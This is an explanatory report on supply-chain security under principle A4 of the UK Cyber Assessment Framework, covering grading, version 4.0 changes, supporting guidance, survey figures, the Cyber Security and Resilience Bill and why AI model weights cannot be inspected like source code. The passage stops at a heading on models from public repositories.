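# Supply-chain security in the UK Cyber Assessment Framework and its application to AI models and datasets

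## The Cyber Assessment Framework and how an assessment is made

The Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) is a method for judging how well an organisation manages the cyber risks to services that the public depends on, such as electricity, water or hospital care. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, wrote and maintains it. The CAF calls such a service an essential function and the organisation responsible for it the operator. One of the framework's 14 principles, A4, concerns the risks that reach an operator through its suppliers. Since version 4.0, released on 6 August 2025 according to NCC Group's *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4*, A4 has also covered the security of the software that suppliers provide. Some of that software now contains AI models, whose workings nobody can read in the way an engineer reads a program. Whether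 an operator that relies on such a model can meet A4 depends partly on how an assessor reaches a grade.

### Who uses the framework

The CAF has no legal force of its own. NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* describes the framework as a tool to support regulation. It says that NCSC has no regulatory responsibilities and tells operators to ask their regulators whether they should use the CAF.

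The main law behind CAF assessments is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, in force since 10 May 2018. The Regulations apply to operators in transport, energy, water, health and digital infrastructure, and to online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. An operator must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to its systems and limit the effect of incidents, and must report any incident that significantly disrupts the service. The Regulations do not list specific measures, so regulators use the CAF to fill that gap.

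In the energy sector, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) and the regulator Ofgem are joint authorities for electricity and gas under the Regulations, and Ofgem handles daily compliance and enforcement. DESNZ's consultation paper *Large Load Controllers* (2026) covers companies that remotely control car chargers, heat pumps and batteries totalling 300 megawatts or more. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring these companies under the Regulations. Each year they would send Ofgem a self-assessment against the CAF and a plan for fixing any shortfalls. Using the CAF is not mandatory, though DESNZ strongly encourages it. The department also does not treat the target grades as a compliance standard, and the authorities may act against an operator whose measures they find inadequate, even on a matter the targets leave out. A good CAF result is therefore evidence,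 but not proof, that an operator has met its legal duty.

Central government has committed itself more firmly to the framework. Under Government Security Group's *Cyber standard*, government organisations "shall" meet the CAF targets for their critical systems and "should" meet them for all systems. They must also put their critical systems through GovAssure, in which an independent reviewer checks the organisation's own assessment. The NHS has rebuilt its Data Security and Protection Toolkit, health organisations' yearly self-assessment, around the CAF. Humber and North Yorkshire ICB (2024), a local NHS body, told its board that organisations grade themselves and then commission independent auditors, who test a selection of outcomes each year. Computer Weekly's *NCSC updates CNI Cyber Assessment Framework* reports that nearly every UK body with powers over cyber security was using the framework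 by version 4.0.

### Structure

Version 4.0 has four objectives, 14 principles and 41 contributing outcomes. A principle describes a broad result, and a contributing outcome is a narrower result that an assessor can grade. Each contributing outcome has a code, such as A2.c.

| Objective | Principles, with the number of contributing outcomes in each |
|---|---|
| A. Managing security risk | Governance (3), risk management (3), asset management (1), supply chain (2) |
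| B. Protecting against cyber attack | Service protection policies, processes and procedures (2), identity and access control (4), data security (5), system security (4), resilient networks and systems (3), staff awareness and training (2) |
| C. Detecting cyber security events | Security monitoring (6), threat hunting (1) |
| D. Minimising the impact of incidents | Response and recovery planning (3), lessons learned (2) |

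All of these describe results, and the NCSC leaves the method to the operator, partly because circumstances differ and partly to discourage what it calls tick-box exercises. A sector can add to the common core. Ofgem has a fifth objective on physical security and wider resilience, which appears in DESNZ's *CAF Overlay for the Load Control sub-sector* (2026), a draft guide to applying the CAF. The NHS toolkit covers information governance as well as cyber security, and has 47 outcomes under five objectives.

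The previous version, 3.2, had 39 contributing outcomes, only one of them under A4. It is still in use. Government Security Group's *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026), the template for government reviewers, gives 3.2 as the version for a 2025–26 review, while the DESNZ draft already includes indicators from 4.0. A grade for A4 is therefore hard to interpret unless the version is stated.

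### How an assessor reaches a grade

Each contributing outcome has a table of indicators of good practice, which are statements that may be true or false of the operator. The red column describes an operator that has not achieved the outcome, and the green column describes one that has. Many tables also have an amber column for "partially achieved".

Outcome A2.c, on assurance, has only red and green columns. One of its three red statements describes an organisation that takes vendors' claims at face value, and another describes one that assumes it is secure because it knows of no problems so far. One of the five green statements is that a third party can verify the organisation's confidence in its own security. An outcome is normally graded "not achieved" if any red statement is true, and "achieved" only if every green statement is true. "Partially achieved" likewise requires all the amber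 statements to be true, and the NCSC warns assessors against giving that grade for "doing something vaguely relevant".

These rules apply only "normally", and they do not determine a grade when an operator avoids every red statement in A2.c but fails to meet one of the green ones. The NCSC describes grading as "primarily a matter of expert judgement". The indicators inform that judgement, but an assessor may also have to consider other factors.

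The NCSC makes an explicit exception for green indicators, which may not apply where the operator has compensating measures, meaning other safeguards that meet the requirements of the relevant objective. The red column has only the word "normally", so an operator has a harder case to make when a red statement is true of it. This difference will matter for AI, because one of the red statements under A4 concerns what a software supplier knows about its own product. GovAssure's wording, in Government Security Group's *Introduction to the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF)*, is a little looser. Compensating controls can support either "achieved" or "partially achieved" if the organisation supplies evidence, and reviewers must take them into account.

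In GovAssure, the organisation justifies each grade in a summary of up to 1,500 words. The reviewer may then raise or lower the grade, according to Government Security Group's *GovAssure detailed contributing outcome summary guidance*. The model report illustrates this with mock results for an imaginary Ministry of Ministries. The ministry counts all four of its system-security outcomes as met, but the reviewer accepts only three. The principle is therefore "not met", because a principle passes only if every outcome under it passes. On risk management, the reviewer raises the number of outcomes met from one of two to both. The NCSC's own rule is nearly as strict, since an organisation will normally need to achieve all the outcomes to satisfy a principle fully. Because A4 now has two outcomes, an operator that handles its suppliers excellently can still fail to satisfy A4 fully because of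 the software outcome.

### Profiles

An operator works towards a CAF profile, a set of target grades with "achieved" for some outcomes, "partially achieved" for others, and some perhaps marked as not applicable. Few operators aim for "achieved" on all 41 outcomes, and the Government Security Group considers that doing so would probably be disproportionate to the risk for an ordinary government system. The regulator or other oversight body for the sector sets the profile. The NCSC helps with the method but declines to decide what counts as proportionate.

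NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework*, the introductory page to its guidance, describes two types of profile, which assume different attackers. The Basic Profile is the same for all sectors and assumes common attacks by attackers with basic capability. An Enhanced Profile is specific to a sector and assumes attackers with more skill and resources. The guidance also includes a page on another profile, NCSC's *Core Profile*.

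Because of profiles, "meeting a principle" can mean either reaching the profile's target or fully satisfying the principle as the NCSC defines it. In the NHS profile, NHS England expects only "partially achieved" for outcome D1.a, the incident response plan. A hospital with that grade has met its target but has not fully satisfied the principle. An operator could likewise meet its profile's target for A4 without fully satisfying A4.

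Setting the targets involves some analysis and some bargaining. For the two government profiles, Baseline and Enhanced, officials modelled the most damaging likely attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and chose the indicators that would make those attacks less effective. Even the Enhanced profile does not assume that a system can keep out an advanced state adversary. For large load controllers, DESNZ listed ways in which an attack could cause losses, scored each for threat and impact, and matched the countermeasures to CAF indicators. It then tested the draft with industry and proposed lowering some of the targets to allow for old equipment that is hard to patch and for the variety of businesses involved. The department names cost and feasibility among the factors it considered.

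The government profiles are behind a sign-in page, and DESNZ sends out the load-control profile by email because it is sensitive, so outsiders cannot simply look up which grade on A4 these bodies expect.

### What a supply-chain attack looks like

A supplier can harm an operator just by failing. In the summer of 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs pathology laboratories, with ransomware. According to *Computer Weekly*, the attack significantly disrupted NHS services in south London. In a true supply-chain attack, the attacker uses the supplier to reach its customers, usually through a product they already trust.

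The standard example of a supply-chain attack is the one on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors large computer networks. Intruders, whom the US and British governments later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the machines SolarWinds used to turn its source code into finished software. They planted a tool that replaced a file with an altered version during the build and then restored the original, so the stored source code looked clean. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates with its digital certificate and began shipping them in March 2020. Around 18,000 customers received them. The intruders went on to exploit a much smaller group, which US officials put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

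Nobody noticed until December 2020, when the security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network back to Orion. A customer who had checked the update's signature would have found it valid, since SolarWinds had issued the file. But once FireEye's analysts knew where to look, they could take the file apart and read what the added code did, including how it lay idle for up to two weeks before contacting its controllers.

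### Models, weights, training and datasets

Reading the altered part of the software settled the SolarWinds case, but this step has no good equivalent for an AI model. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on weights, which are numbers set by training rather than written by a programmer. A dataset is the collection of examples used in training.

Suppose a water company wants warning of pump failures. A very small model might compute

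score = w₁ × temperature + w₂ × vibration + b

and raise an alarm when the score is high. Here w₁, w₂ and b are the weights. The dataset might hold 10,000 past pairs of readings, each with a note of whether the pump failed soon afterwards. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The training program computes the score for an example, compares it with what happened to the pump, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. It then moves each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

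w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

The term ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over the dataset until the loss stops falling much. People chose the formula, the examples and the step size, but the program produced the final weights.

An engineer can still interpret a model with three weights. If w₂ is large, vibration strongly affects the prediction. A language model learns by the same rule, using text as its dataset and predicting the next word or piece of a word, but it has billions of weights arranged in layers, with each layer working on the output of the one before. Each weight affects the answers to many unrelated questions, and nobody can say what it means on its own. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a file of about 14 gigabytes. Someone reading one weight per second would need more than 220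 years to finish and would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves.

Source code differs from model weights because programmers write it as explicit instructions. A reviewer who wants to know whether a program contacts an outside computer can search for the instruction that does so. Even without the source, an analyst can often recover something close to it from the finished file, as FireEye's analysts did. A reviewer can also read the ordinary code that loads a model's weights and carries out the arithmetic. But the same code can run sound or sabotaged weights, so reading it doesn't show whether the weights have been sabotaged.

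The dataset is easier to read than the weights, at least in samples, though a large language model's dataset may contain trillions of words. Even with a complete copy, nobody can work out what a model learns from the dataset by reading it, because that depends on how the examples interact over millions of small adjustments to the weights.

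## What the supply-chain principle requires

The NCSC wrote Principle A4 about suppliers and software in general, and it does not mention AI. The principle has 40 indicators of good practice under two outcomes. Outcome A4.a, on suppliers, has 21, and outcome A4.b, on secure software development and support, has 19. The indicators differ in who must know something, who must be able to prove it, and how strong an attacker the operator must plan for.

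### Suppliers: outcome A4.a

An operator normally fails the outcome if any one of the four red statements is true of it. One is that it does not know what data its suppliers hold or how they manage it. Another is that it can see little or nothing of the sub-contractors who do part of the work. A third is that it does not know which contracts are relevant to security, or that those contracts lack suitable security obligations. The fourth is that suppliers can access its systems without limits or monitoring, or by a route that bypasses its own controls. For example, a water company would normally fail if its pump manufacturer could log in at any hour through a connection that bypasses the company's firewall, even if their contract were well drafted.

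The amber and green columns cover similar ground at two levels.

| Matter | Partially achieved | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the supply chain | The operator understands the general risks and knows how far the chain extends, sub-contractors included | The operator understands the chain deeply, along with the wider risks it faces |
| Suppliers' own security | Suppliers can demonstrate security suited to common threats | Critical suppliers can demonstrate security suited to capable and well-resourced attackers |
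| Information that suppliers hold | The operator is confident of its protection from common threats | The operator is confident of its protection from capable and well-resourced attackers |
| Contracts | Relevant contracts contain suitable security obligations | The same, and the operator manages contracts actively and defines each side's responsibilities |
| Connections | The operator knows every third-party connection and has assurance that each meets its requirements | The operator manages all connections and data sharing effectively and proportionately |
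| Incidents | The operator's plans allow for incidents in the supply chain | Where appropriate, the operator's and suppliers' incident processes support each other |
| Who the supplier is | No indicator | The operator weighs ownership, nationality, partnerships, competitors, sub-contractors and approach to security when it buys |
| Subversion of the supply chain | No indicator | The operator considers the risk from capable and well-resourced attackers |

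The two kinds of attacker in the table also appear in outcome A2.b, on understanding threat. At the amber level, an operator knows the common types of attack, keeps that knowledge current and learns from common incidents. At the green level, the operator works out each step a capable attacker would need to take to reach a likely target, and justifies the measures the operator could use at each step. Without this analysis, an operator has little basis for judging whether a supplier could withstand such an attacker.

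The statement about supply-chain subversion by capable and well-resourced attackers, such as the SolarWinds intruders, appears only in the green "achieved" column. An operator can therefore reach "partially achieved" without having considered such an attack.

The green column's tougher demand applies only to critical suppliers, while the amber column requires suppliers to the relevant systems in general to be able to demonstrate adequate security. The water company would apply the green demand to the firm that maintains its pump controls, but perhaps not to the firm that supplies its staff rota software.

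Two companies can sell equally secure products and still pose different risks because of their ownership or nationality. For instance, a foreign government might be able to put pressure on the owner of one of them. The NCSC doesn't list acceptable countries in A4, but leaves the operator to weigh nationality with the other factors when deciding what to buy.

The amber statement on incidents concerns the operator's own plans. A hospital that has worked out how to treat patients while its pathology supplier is offline, as hospitals in south London had to in 2024, would meet much of it. For "achieved", the supplier's incident process must also help the hospital's where appropriate, which would probably mean agreeing in advance who calls whom and what each side will share.

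### Software: outcome A4.b

A supplier that signs strict contracts and protects its own network well can still ship a dangerous product. The aim of A4.b is for the operator to "actively maximise" its use of secure and supported software, whether it buys the software or writes it.

| Matter | Not achieved | Partially achieved | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition and provenance | The supplier is unaware of them | The supplier can demonstrate a limited understanding | The supplier can demonstrate a thorough understanding, third-party components included, and someone monitors those components for new vulnerabilities throughout the product's life |
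| Development method | No indicator | The supplier uses secure development principles and practices | The supplier uses an established framework, and a detailed, current understanding of threats informs development |
| Environments where people write, test and run the software | No indicator | The operator considers them secure enough against common threats | The operator considers them secure enough against capable and well-resourced attackers |
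| Testing | Little or none | A range of methods covers the whole development lifecycle | No indicator |
| Updates | They often cause new problems or fail to fix old ones | The operator has arranged to receive them promptly, and gets all software through secure channels | The operator can attest to the authenticity and integrity of software and updates |
| Vulnerabilities and incidents | Vulnerabilities turn up that would have been trivially easy to mitigate | The supplier finds, reports and mitigates vulnerabilities, and tells the operator of significant events | No indicator |
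| Open-source software | No indicator | The operator has taken proportionate steps to gain and keep enough confidence in it | No indicator |
| Support | No indicator | The operator has suitable support and maintenance arrangements | No indicator |

Composition means what the software is made of, and provenance means where its parts came from and what people did to them along the way. Both matter because few suppliers write everything they sell. In December 2021 a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. Attackers could use the flaw to take over a machine, and many organisations did not know whether the products they had bought contained Log4j. A supplier that kept a list of its components could tell them in minutes, while one without a list had to search its own product first.

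The NCSC does not define "limited" or "thorough". A supplier would probably count as having a limited understanding if it can name the components its own programmers chose but not the components those depend on. The green statement is more definite. It covers third-party components and requires monitoring for as long as the product lasts, so a perfect list from the day of sale would not be enough.

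The columns also differ in that the red statement is about what the supplier knows, while the amber and green statements are about what it "can demonstrate". A supplier that fully understands its product but refuses to show this to anyone doesn't make the red statement true, but it doesn't meet the amber one either. The operator then fits neither column, and the assessor has to use judgement. The supplier may refuse for ordinary commercial reasons, such as keeping a design from competitors.

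The wording "supplier(s)" is also unclear. A large operator may run software from hundreds of companies, and on a literal reading the red statement would be true if just one small supplier did not know its own product. The word "maximise" in the outcome's description suggests that the outcome is a matter of degree. An assessor would presumably give more weight to software that the essential function depends on, but the text leaves this open.

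An "achieved" rating requires the supplier to use an established framework for secure development. The NCSC gives two examples, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from the US standards institute NIST and Microsoft's Secure Development Lifecycle. Both set out practices for the whole life of a program, from design to the handling of flaws after release. Techniques for spotting weaknesses early include threat modelling, in which designers ask how someone might attack the program and change the design accordingly.

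The NCSC lists several testing methods. Static analysis means examining the code without running it, and dynamic analysis means observing the program as it runs. Unit tests check small pieces separately, and integration tests check that the pieces work together. The testing regime must also include functional tests, which check whether the program does its job, and non-functional tests, which check qualities such as speed and resistance to attack. The indicator doesn't specify who does the testing, so for bought software it could be the supplier, the operator or both.

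The table shows testing only in the red and amber columns, and secure channels, open-source software and support only in the amber one. If the rule that "achieved" needs every green statement is taken literally, an operator could earn the higher grade while failing some conditions of the lower one. The NCSC can hardly have intended this. It calls the indicators important examples that an assessor may need to supplement, so a careful assessor can read the columns as cumulative. But in A4.a the green column repeats the amber statement on contracts word for word, which suggests that the columns there are meant to stand alone.

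The statements about development environments deal most directly with the kind of attack that hit SolarWinds. They are also among the weakest in the table, because the operator only has to "consider" those environments secure enough, and the supplier does not have to demonstrate anything. The last green statement is stricter, because the operator must be able to vouch that the software is what the supplier issued. A SolarWinds customer could still have met this requirement with the sabotaged update, because SolarWinds did issue it.

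### What changed from version 3.2

The NCSC's list of changes, *Cyber Assessment Framework V4.0* (2025), marks all 19 indicators in A4.b as new. Version 3.2 already required an operator seeking "achieved" to consider capable attackers subverting its supply chain, but none of its A4 indicators covered how a supplier designs, builds or tests a product. It also gave the operator no specific questions to ask about the software that might carry such an attack.

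The changes to A4.a are smaller, but some of them matter. The green column grew from seven indicators to ten. Two of the additions come from splitting longer statements, and the third requires critical suppliers to be able to demonstrate security against capable attackers. The amber column gained a matching statement about common threats. Operators could rely more on their own knowledge and contracts under 3.2, but 4.0 requires suppliers to be able to provide evidence of their security.

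The NCSC also added a supplier's ownership and its approach to cyber security to the factors an operator must consider. These factors must now affect purchasing decisions, whereas in version 3.2 they informed risk assessment and procurement processes. Information "shared with" suppliers became information "held by" them, which would include data a supplier collects for itself, such as readings from equipment it has installed. The principle now refers to "suppliers" instead of "external suppliers". The NCSC does not explain this change, but it fits an outcome that also covers software the operator writes itself.

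Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Updates Cyber Assessment Framework to Build UK CNI Resilience* quotes the NCSC as saying it updated the framework because the threat to critical services had kept growing, attackers' methods had changed, and the gap between the threat and the country's ability to defend itself was widening. Secure software was one of four main changes, along with a deeper understanding of attackers, better monitoring and threat hunting, and wider coverage of AI-related risks.

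The consultancy Bridewell gives a more specific explanation in *Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) v4.0 Explained*. It says that many organisations still accept vendors' security claims at face value, and that operators of critical infrastructure have the buying power to insist on better, which would also benefit the vendors' other customers. Bridewell expects some organisations to find the new requirements a significant challenge, since they may have to renegotiate contracts. This seems right, particularly for small operators, which have much less buying power when dealing with very large software companies.

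The new outcome, A4.b, is reaching assessments slowly. The 2025–26 round of GovAssure still used version 3.2, so it produced no grades for A4.b. According to Local Digital's *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government*, councils planned to wait until September 2026 to start moving to version 4.0, partly to allow time to set a suitable profile.

### Guidance on meeting the principle

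The NCSC had been advising on supply chains for years before it wrote A4.b. It published 12 principles of supply-chain security in January 2018, according to Prevalent's *NCSC Guidance for Supply Chain Cyber Security and Third-Party Risk Management*. GSMA's *NCSC Supply chain security guidance* notes that they cover physical security and people as well as computers. The principles fall into four groups. In the first, an organisation works out what it needs to protect, who its suppliers are and what risk they pose. In the second, it sets minimum requirements, puts them into contracts and supports its suppliers when incidents happen. In the third, it checks that suppliers do what they agreed to, and in the fourth, it works to improve security over time and build trust. An operator that followed all 12 principles would have covered most of the amber column of A4.a.

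In October 2022 the NCSC added guidance on putting the principles into practice, in five stages:

1. Before starting, the organisation learns why it should care about supply-chain security and who needs to be involved.
2. It develops a method for assessing suppliers.
3. It applies the method to new suppliers.
4. It brings existing suppliers under the same method.
5. It keeps improving the method.

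In the third stage, according to a legal summary on LexBlog, the buyer decides whether a purchase needs a risk assessment or checks on the supplier, writes its security controls into the contract, and monitors compliance until the contract ends. The buyer then shuts off the supplier's access to its systems. An operator that skips this step may leave a former supplier with the kind of unmonitored access described in the red column. Existing contracts are harder because the buyer has already agreed the terms. For cloud services, the UK government also points its own organisations to the NCSC's cloud security principles.

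All of this concerns the supplier as an organisation. For the product, the closest match to A4.b is the UK government's *Software Security Code of Practice*, which officials wrote with experts from the NCSC, industry and universities. It was published on 7 May 2025, three months before CAF 4.0. Taylor Wessing's *UK government publishes Software Security Code of Practice for software vendors* (2025) describes the code as voluntary and says it draws on the American SSDF and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. According to Deloitte's *Secure by design*, the government reduced the 21 provisions in a 2024 draft to 14 principles.

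The principles fall under four themes: design and development, the security of the build environment, deployment and maintenance, and communication with customers. Vendors are to follow an established development framework, understand the composition of their software, test it before release, protect the machines that build it and distribute it securely. They also commit to sending timely updates and telling customers about serious incidents. Nearly every statement about a supplier in A4.b has a counterpart in these principles.

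An operator can therefore ask a vendor for its assessment against the Code. The self-assessment template, NCSC's *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025), breaks each principle into claims. The first claim under the first principle is that the vendor has documented its development framework. The vendor enters its evidence and its arguments or assumptions beside each claim. If the vendor does not fully meet a claim, the assessor works out what that means for the principle, usually by treating the gap as a risk. The completed form gives an operator much more to examine than a brochure would, but the vendor fills it in, so an operator that filed it without checking it would be taking the vendor's claims at face value.

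The Code helps less with the green column. Taylor Wessing describes its measures as fundamental ones to expect from any organisation that sells software to businesses, and the Code has no separate tier for vendors whose customers face capable attackers. It also does little for an operator that downloads open-source software directly, since there may be no vendor to fill in the template.

### Cyber Essentials as a baseline for suppliers

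Many buyers ask suppliers for Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for five basic technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over who has access, and protection from malicious software. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on testing by an independent assessor. NCSC's *Secure your supply chain* provides large organisations with a December 2025 guide to spreading the scheme among their suppliers and a tool for checking whether a company holds a certificate. Holding a certificate can spare a supplier from answering much the same questionnaire for every customer.

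The NCSC gives the example of a large wealth-management company that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. Security incidents fell by around 80%. This is a before-and-after figure from one company, so other changes may explain part of the fall, but the size of the drop suggests that certification helped.

NCSC's *Cyber Security Resilience Bill policy statement* describes the scheme as a source of independent evidence against CAF outcomes. The scheme fits the amber statement about suppliers and common threats very well, since it protects against common attacks. It is weak evidence that a supplier could resist a capable attacker. It is weaker still for A4.b, because the certificate covers the computers a company works on, and a company with a well-run network can still write poor software.

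A document on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill published by UK Parliament criticises supplier assurance more broadly. It argues that Cyber Essentials is useful for basic hygiene, but that people increasingly misread the certificate as a sign of resilience in medium and large organisations, and that the Bill does nothing about this false assurance. It also criticises the UK for running several overlapping frameworks without a coherent national approach.

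Version 4.0 partly addresses the first complaint. Because A4 separates common threats from capable attackers, an assessor has grounds to refuse to treat a basic certificate as proof of more than it covers. Version 4.0 does little about the second complaint. It adds demands to one of the existing frameworks and places them on operators. A software supplier that has made no promises in its contract has no duty under the CAF to demonstrate anything, and the Code under which it would do so is voluntary.

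### What an assessor asks to see

The NHS's *Cyber Assessment Framework–aligned Data Security and Protection Toolkit* (2024), a guide for auditors of health organisations, gives the most detailed public account of how to check A4. It predates version 4.0 of the framework and covers only A4.a, for which the NHS expects organisations to reach "partially achieved".

An auditor checking for that grade first finds out how the organisation identifies and records the risks its suppliers pose. The organisation should have a list of every supplier that supports its essential functions, including sub-contractors where possible. The auditor then checks a sample of contracts for security and data-protection obligations, and for a clear record of the data being shared. The organisation must have documented each third-party link to its networks, and the auditor checks what assurance it has about the link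 and the company at the other end. The auditor also examines the organisation's assurances that suppliers protect its information from well-known attacks, and discusses how it would handle an incident at a supplier. The NHS adds a check on the legal basis for sending data abroad.

The auditor looks for signs that the organisation has acted on what it knows about its suppliers before rating it "achieved". It should have examined a supplier's sub-contractors, partnerships and location before taking the supplier on. Decision-makers should have discussed the resulting risks, and the organisation should have short-term and long-term plans for any supplier whose subversion would have unacceptable consequences. The most critical suppliers should have given some assurance that they will help in an incident. The NHS also expects suppliers to hold suitable certificates before the contract is signed,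 and to accept audits by the organisation or an independent auditor.

Nearly all of this evidence is in the customer's own files. The auditor reads contracts, registers and assurances, and does not visit the supplier or test its product. Under the guide, an organisation that cannot identify its sub-contractors, or cannot get assurance about a connection, should document its efforts. That is reasonable for a hospital dealing with a multinational company, but it also means the hospital may get credit for sending letters that went unanswered, even though it learned nothing about its sub-contractors.

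For A4.b, auditors would also need evidence from the supplier itself. A contract can show that the supplier promised to test its software, but not that the supplier understands what the software contains.

### How organisations fare

Few British businesses review the risks from their suppliers. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted between August and December 2025, 15% of businesses said they reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% said they reviewed those from their wider supply chain. The figures were almost the same a year earlier, at 14% and 7%, according to Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey*.

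| Businesses | Share reviewing risks from immediate suppliers |
|---|---|
| Micro | 12% |
| Small | 22% |
| Medium | 30% |
| Large | 48% |
| All | 15% |

These are businesses in general, and most of them don't run an essential function as the CAF defines it. Operators under regulatory pressure may well do better. But an operator's suppliers are often ordinary businesses, and A4.a requires the operator to know about their sub-contractors. If only about one business in 17 looks beyond its immediate suppliers, an operator that asks its suppliers about their sub-contractors will often find that they have never checked.

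Buyers do not always act on problems they know about, either. ISE Magazine's *One in Four Businesses Hit by Supply Chain Cyber Incidents* describes a survey of 500 IT decision-makers, 26% of whom said that in the past year their business had suffered an incident that began in its supply chain. Some 48% had kept working with suppliers despite known concerns about their security or resilience. Some of these buyers may have had no practical alternative. An operator in that position could still satisfy much of A4.a, which is mostly about understanding and managing the risk.

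The schemes meant to help have had limited reach so far. The DSIT survey found that 5% of businesses held Cyber Essentials, up from 3% a year earlier. Among large businesses, the share rose from 21% to 35%. When interviewers named the Software Security Code of Practice, 22% of businesses and 51% of large ones said they had heard of it.

In the same survey, about 31% of businesses were using, adopting or actively considering AI. Of those, 24% had cyber security practices for managing its risks.

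## Who counts as a supplier, and what the state may do about one

Outcome A4.a assumes that an operator has chosen a company, signed a contract with it and can ask it questions. In that setting, a supplier is an organisation that provides the operator with goods, services or software, and a sub-contractor is a company that does part of the supplier's work. "Critical supplier" has two meanings. Under the CAF, the operator decides which of its suppliers are critical, whereas under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill a regulator would decide, and the company would take on legal duties of its own. The firm that maintains a water company's pump controls could easily be critical in the CAF's sense without any regulator designating it.

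A4.a also does not separate whether the operator can trust the supplier from whether the product is sound. SolarWinds shipped a sabotaged update without meaning to harm its customers, and a dishonest stranger can pass on a sound file. Character matters because of what the supplier may already have put into the product and what it can still do after delivery, such as sending a bad update, reading the operator's data or cutting off the service. With AI models, the supplier's power after delivery ranges from almost none to nearly total.

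### What the Bill would add

The Bill is not yet law. The government introduced it in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Both Houses have amended it but have not agreed on a final text. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Lords will examine the Commons' own amendments on 7 December. Even after the Bill becomes an Act, much of it will not take effect until ministers make secondary legislation, the detailed rules under an Act. The government's *Summary of the Bill*, updated in June 2026, lists data centres, critical suppliers, incident reporting and powers of direction among these parts.

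The Bill would extend the 2018 Regulations to medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, and to data centres above certain sizes. Managed service providers often have deep access to many customers' systems, so an attacker who breaks into one provider can reach all of those customers' systems. These companies would take on the security duties that operators already have. They would have to send their regulator a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, and warn customers whom the incident had probably affected. At present, an operator may depend on its contract for such a warning.

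UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as introduced, sets several conditions for critical suppliers. The company must supply an operator or other regulated body directly and rely on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must be able to disrupt the service enough to significantly affect the economy or daily life. The government's example is the 2024 attack on the NHS's pathology supplier, which forced hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

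Peers have proposed both narrowing and widening the definition. Lord Ravensdale's proposal, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would stop regulators designating a company solely because it supplies a single operator. Regulators would also have to consider how easily customers could replace the company and whether ordinary contracts could manage the risk. A wider definition from Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones, in UK Parliament's *Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee*, would cover a company that supplies an operator "through one or more intermediaries", which is how many AI models reach operators, provided the operator materially depends on the company.

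The Bill would also raise the maximum fine, which is currently £17 million. As introduced, it sets the maximum for the most serious breaches of the security duties at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For disobeying a national-security direction, the percentage is 10%.

The Regulations do not mention AI models, so it is unclear whether any of this applies to companies that make them. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to add "an AI product or service", partly to find out whether the government thought the Bill already covered large language models. A model that an operator uses over a network might count as cloud computing, but one that the operator downloads and runs itself is much harder to fit under any of the services the Regulations cover. Other amendments would go further, for example by requiring the government's AI Security Institute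 to approve certain AI products before they become available in the UK.

The government tabled its own amendment on AI on 19 October 2026. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. It doesn't help an operator choosing a model today, but operators might eventually learn from incident reports which products have failed and how.

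### Orders to stop using a vendor

On 24 August 2026 the government published amendments that would let ministers order an operator to stop using a particular vendor. Ministers used a similar power in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 to force equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei out of British 5G networks. The new power would also cover energy, water, transport, health, data centres and managed services.

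Under the clauses as tabled, ministers would first make regulations, normally with Parliament's prior approval, naming the organisations or kinds of organisation that could receive such directions. These could include any business that carries out an activity essential to the economy or daily life, or that supplies goods or services such an activity depends on. A minister could then issue a direction to one of these organisations if its use, or possible use, of another party's goods, services or facilities created a potential risk to national security, and if the direction was necessary and proportionate.

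A direction could forbid new purchases, restrict the use of a product, or require the organisation to modify, disable or remove it. ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* describes a range from phased withdrawal to an outright ban. A direction could apply regardless of where the vendor was based or supplied the product from. Ministers could also set up a scheme requiring operators to refer certain purchases to them in advance, based on criteria such as value, importance to the service or the identity of the vendor.

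Before issuing a direction, the minister would have to consult the recipient and the vendor as far as reasonably practicable, but could skip this on national-security grounds. The minister could also forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction existed. The Record's *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* points out that, unlike the telecoms law, the new clauses would not require ministers to designate the vendor publicly as a risk or send it a copy of the order. The clauses do add a duty to publish a notice naming the recipient, but ministers could withhold details on national-security or commercial grounds. The public could therefore learn that a hospital had received an order without learning whose product it had to remove.

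These orders would fit poorly with the CAF because a direction would override the operator's own judgement of a supplier under A4.a, however well reasoned. A secret direction would also leave other operators uninformed. Suppose ministers order one water company to remove a product and forbid it to say so. Unless ministers sent it an order too, a second company with the same product could examine the vendor carefully, find nothing wrong and earn a good grade. The first company might need permission even to tell an independent assessor why it had changed suppliers.

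### A model from a public repository

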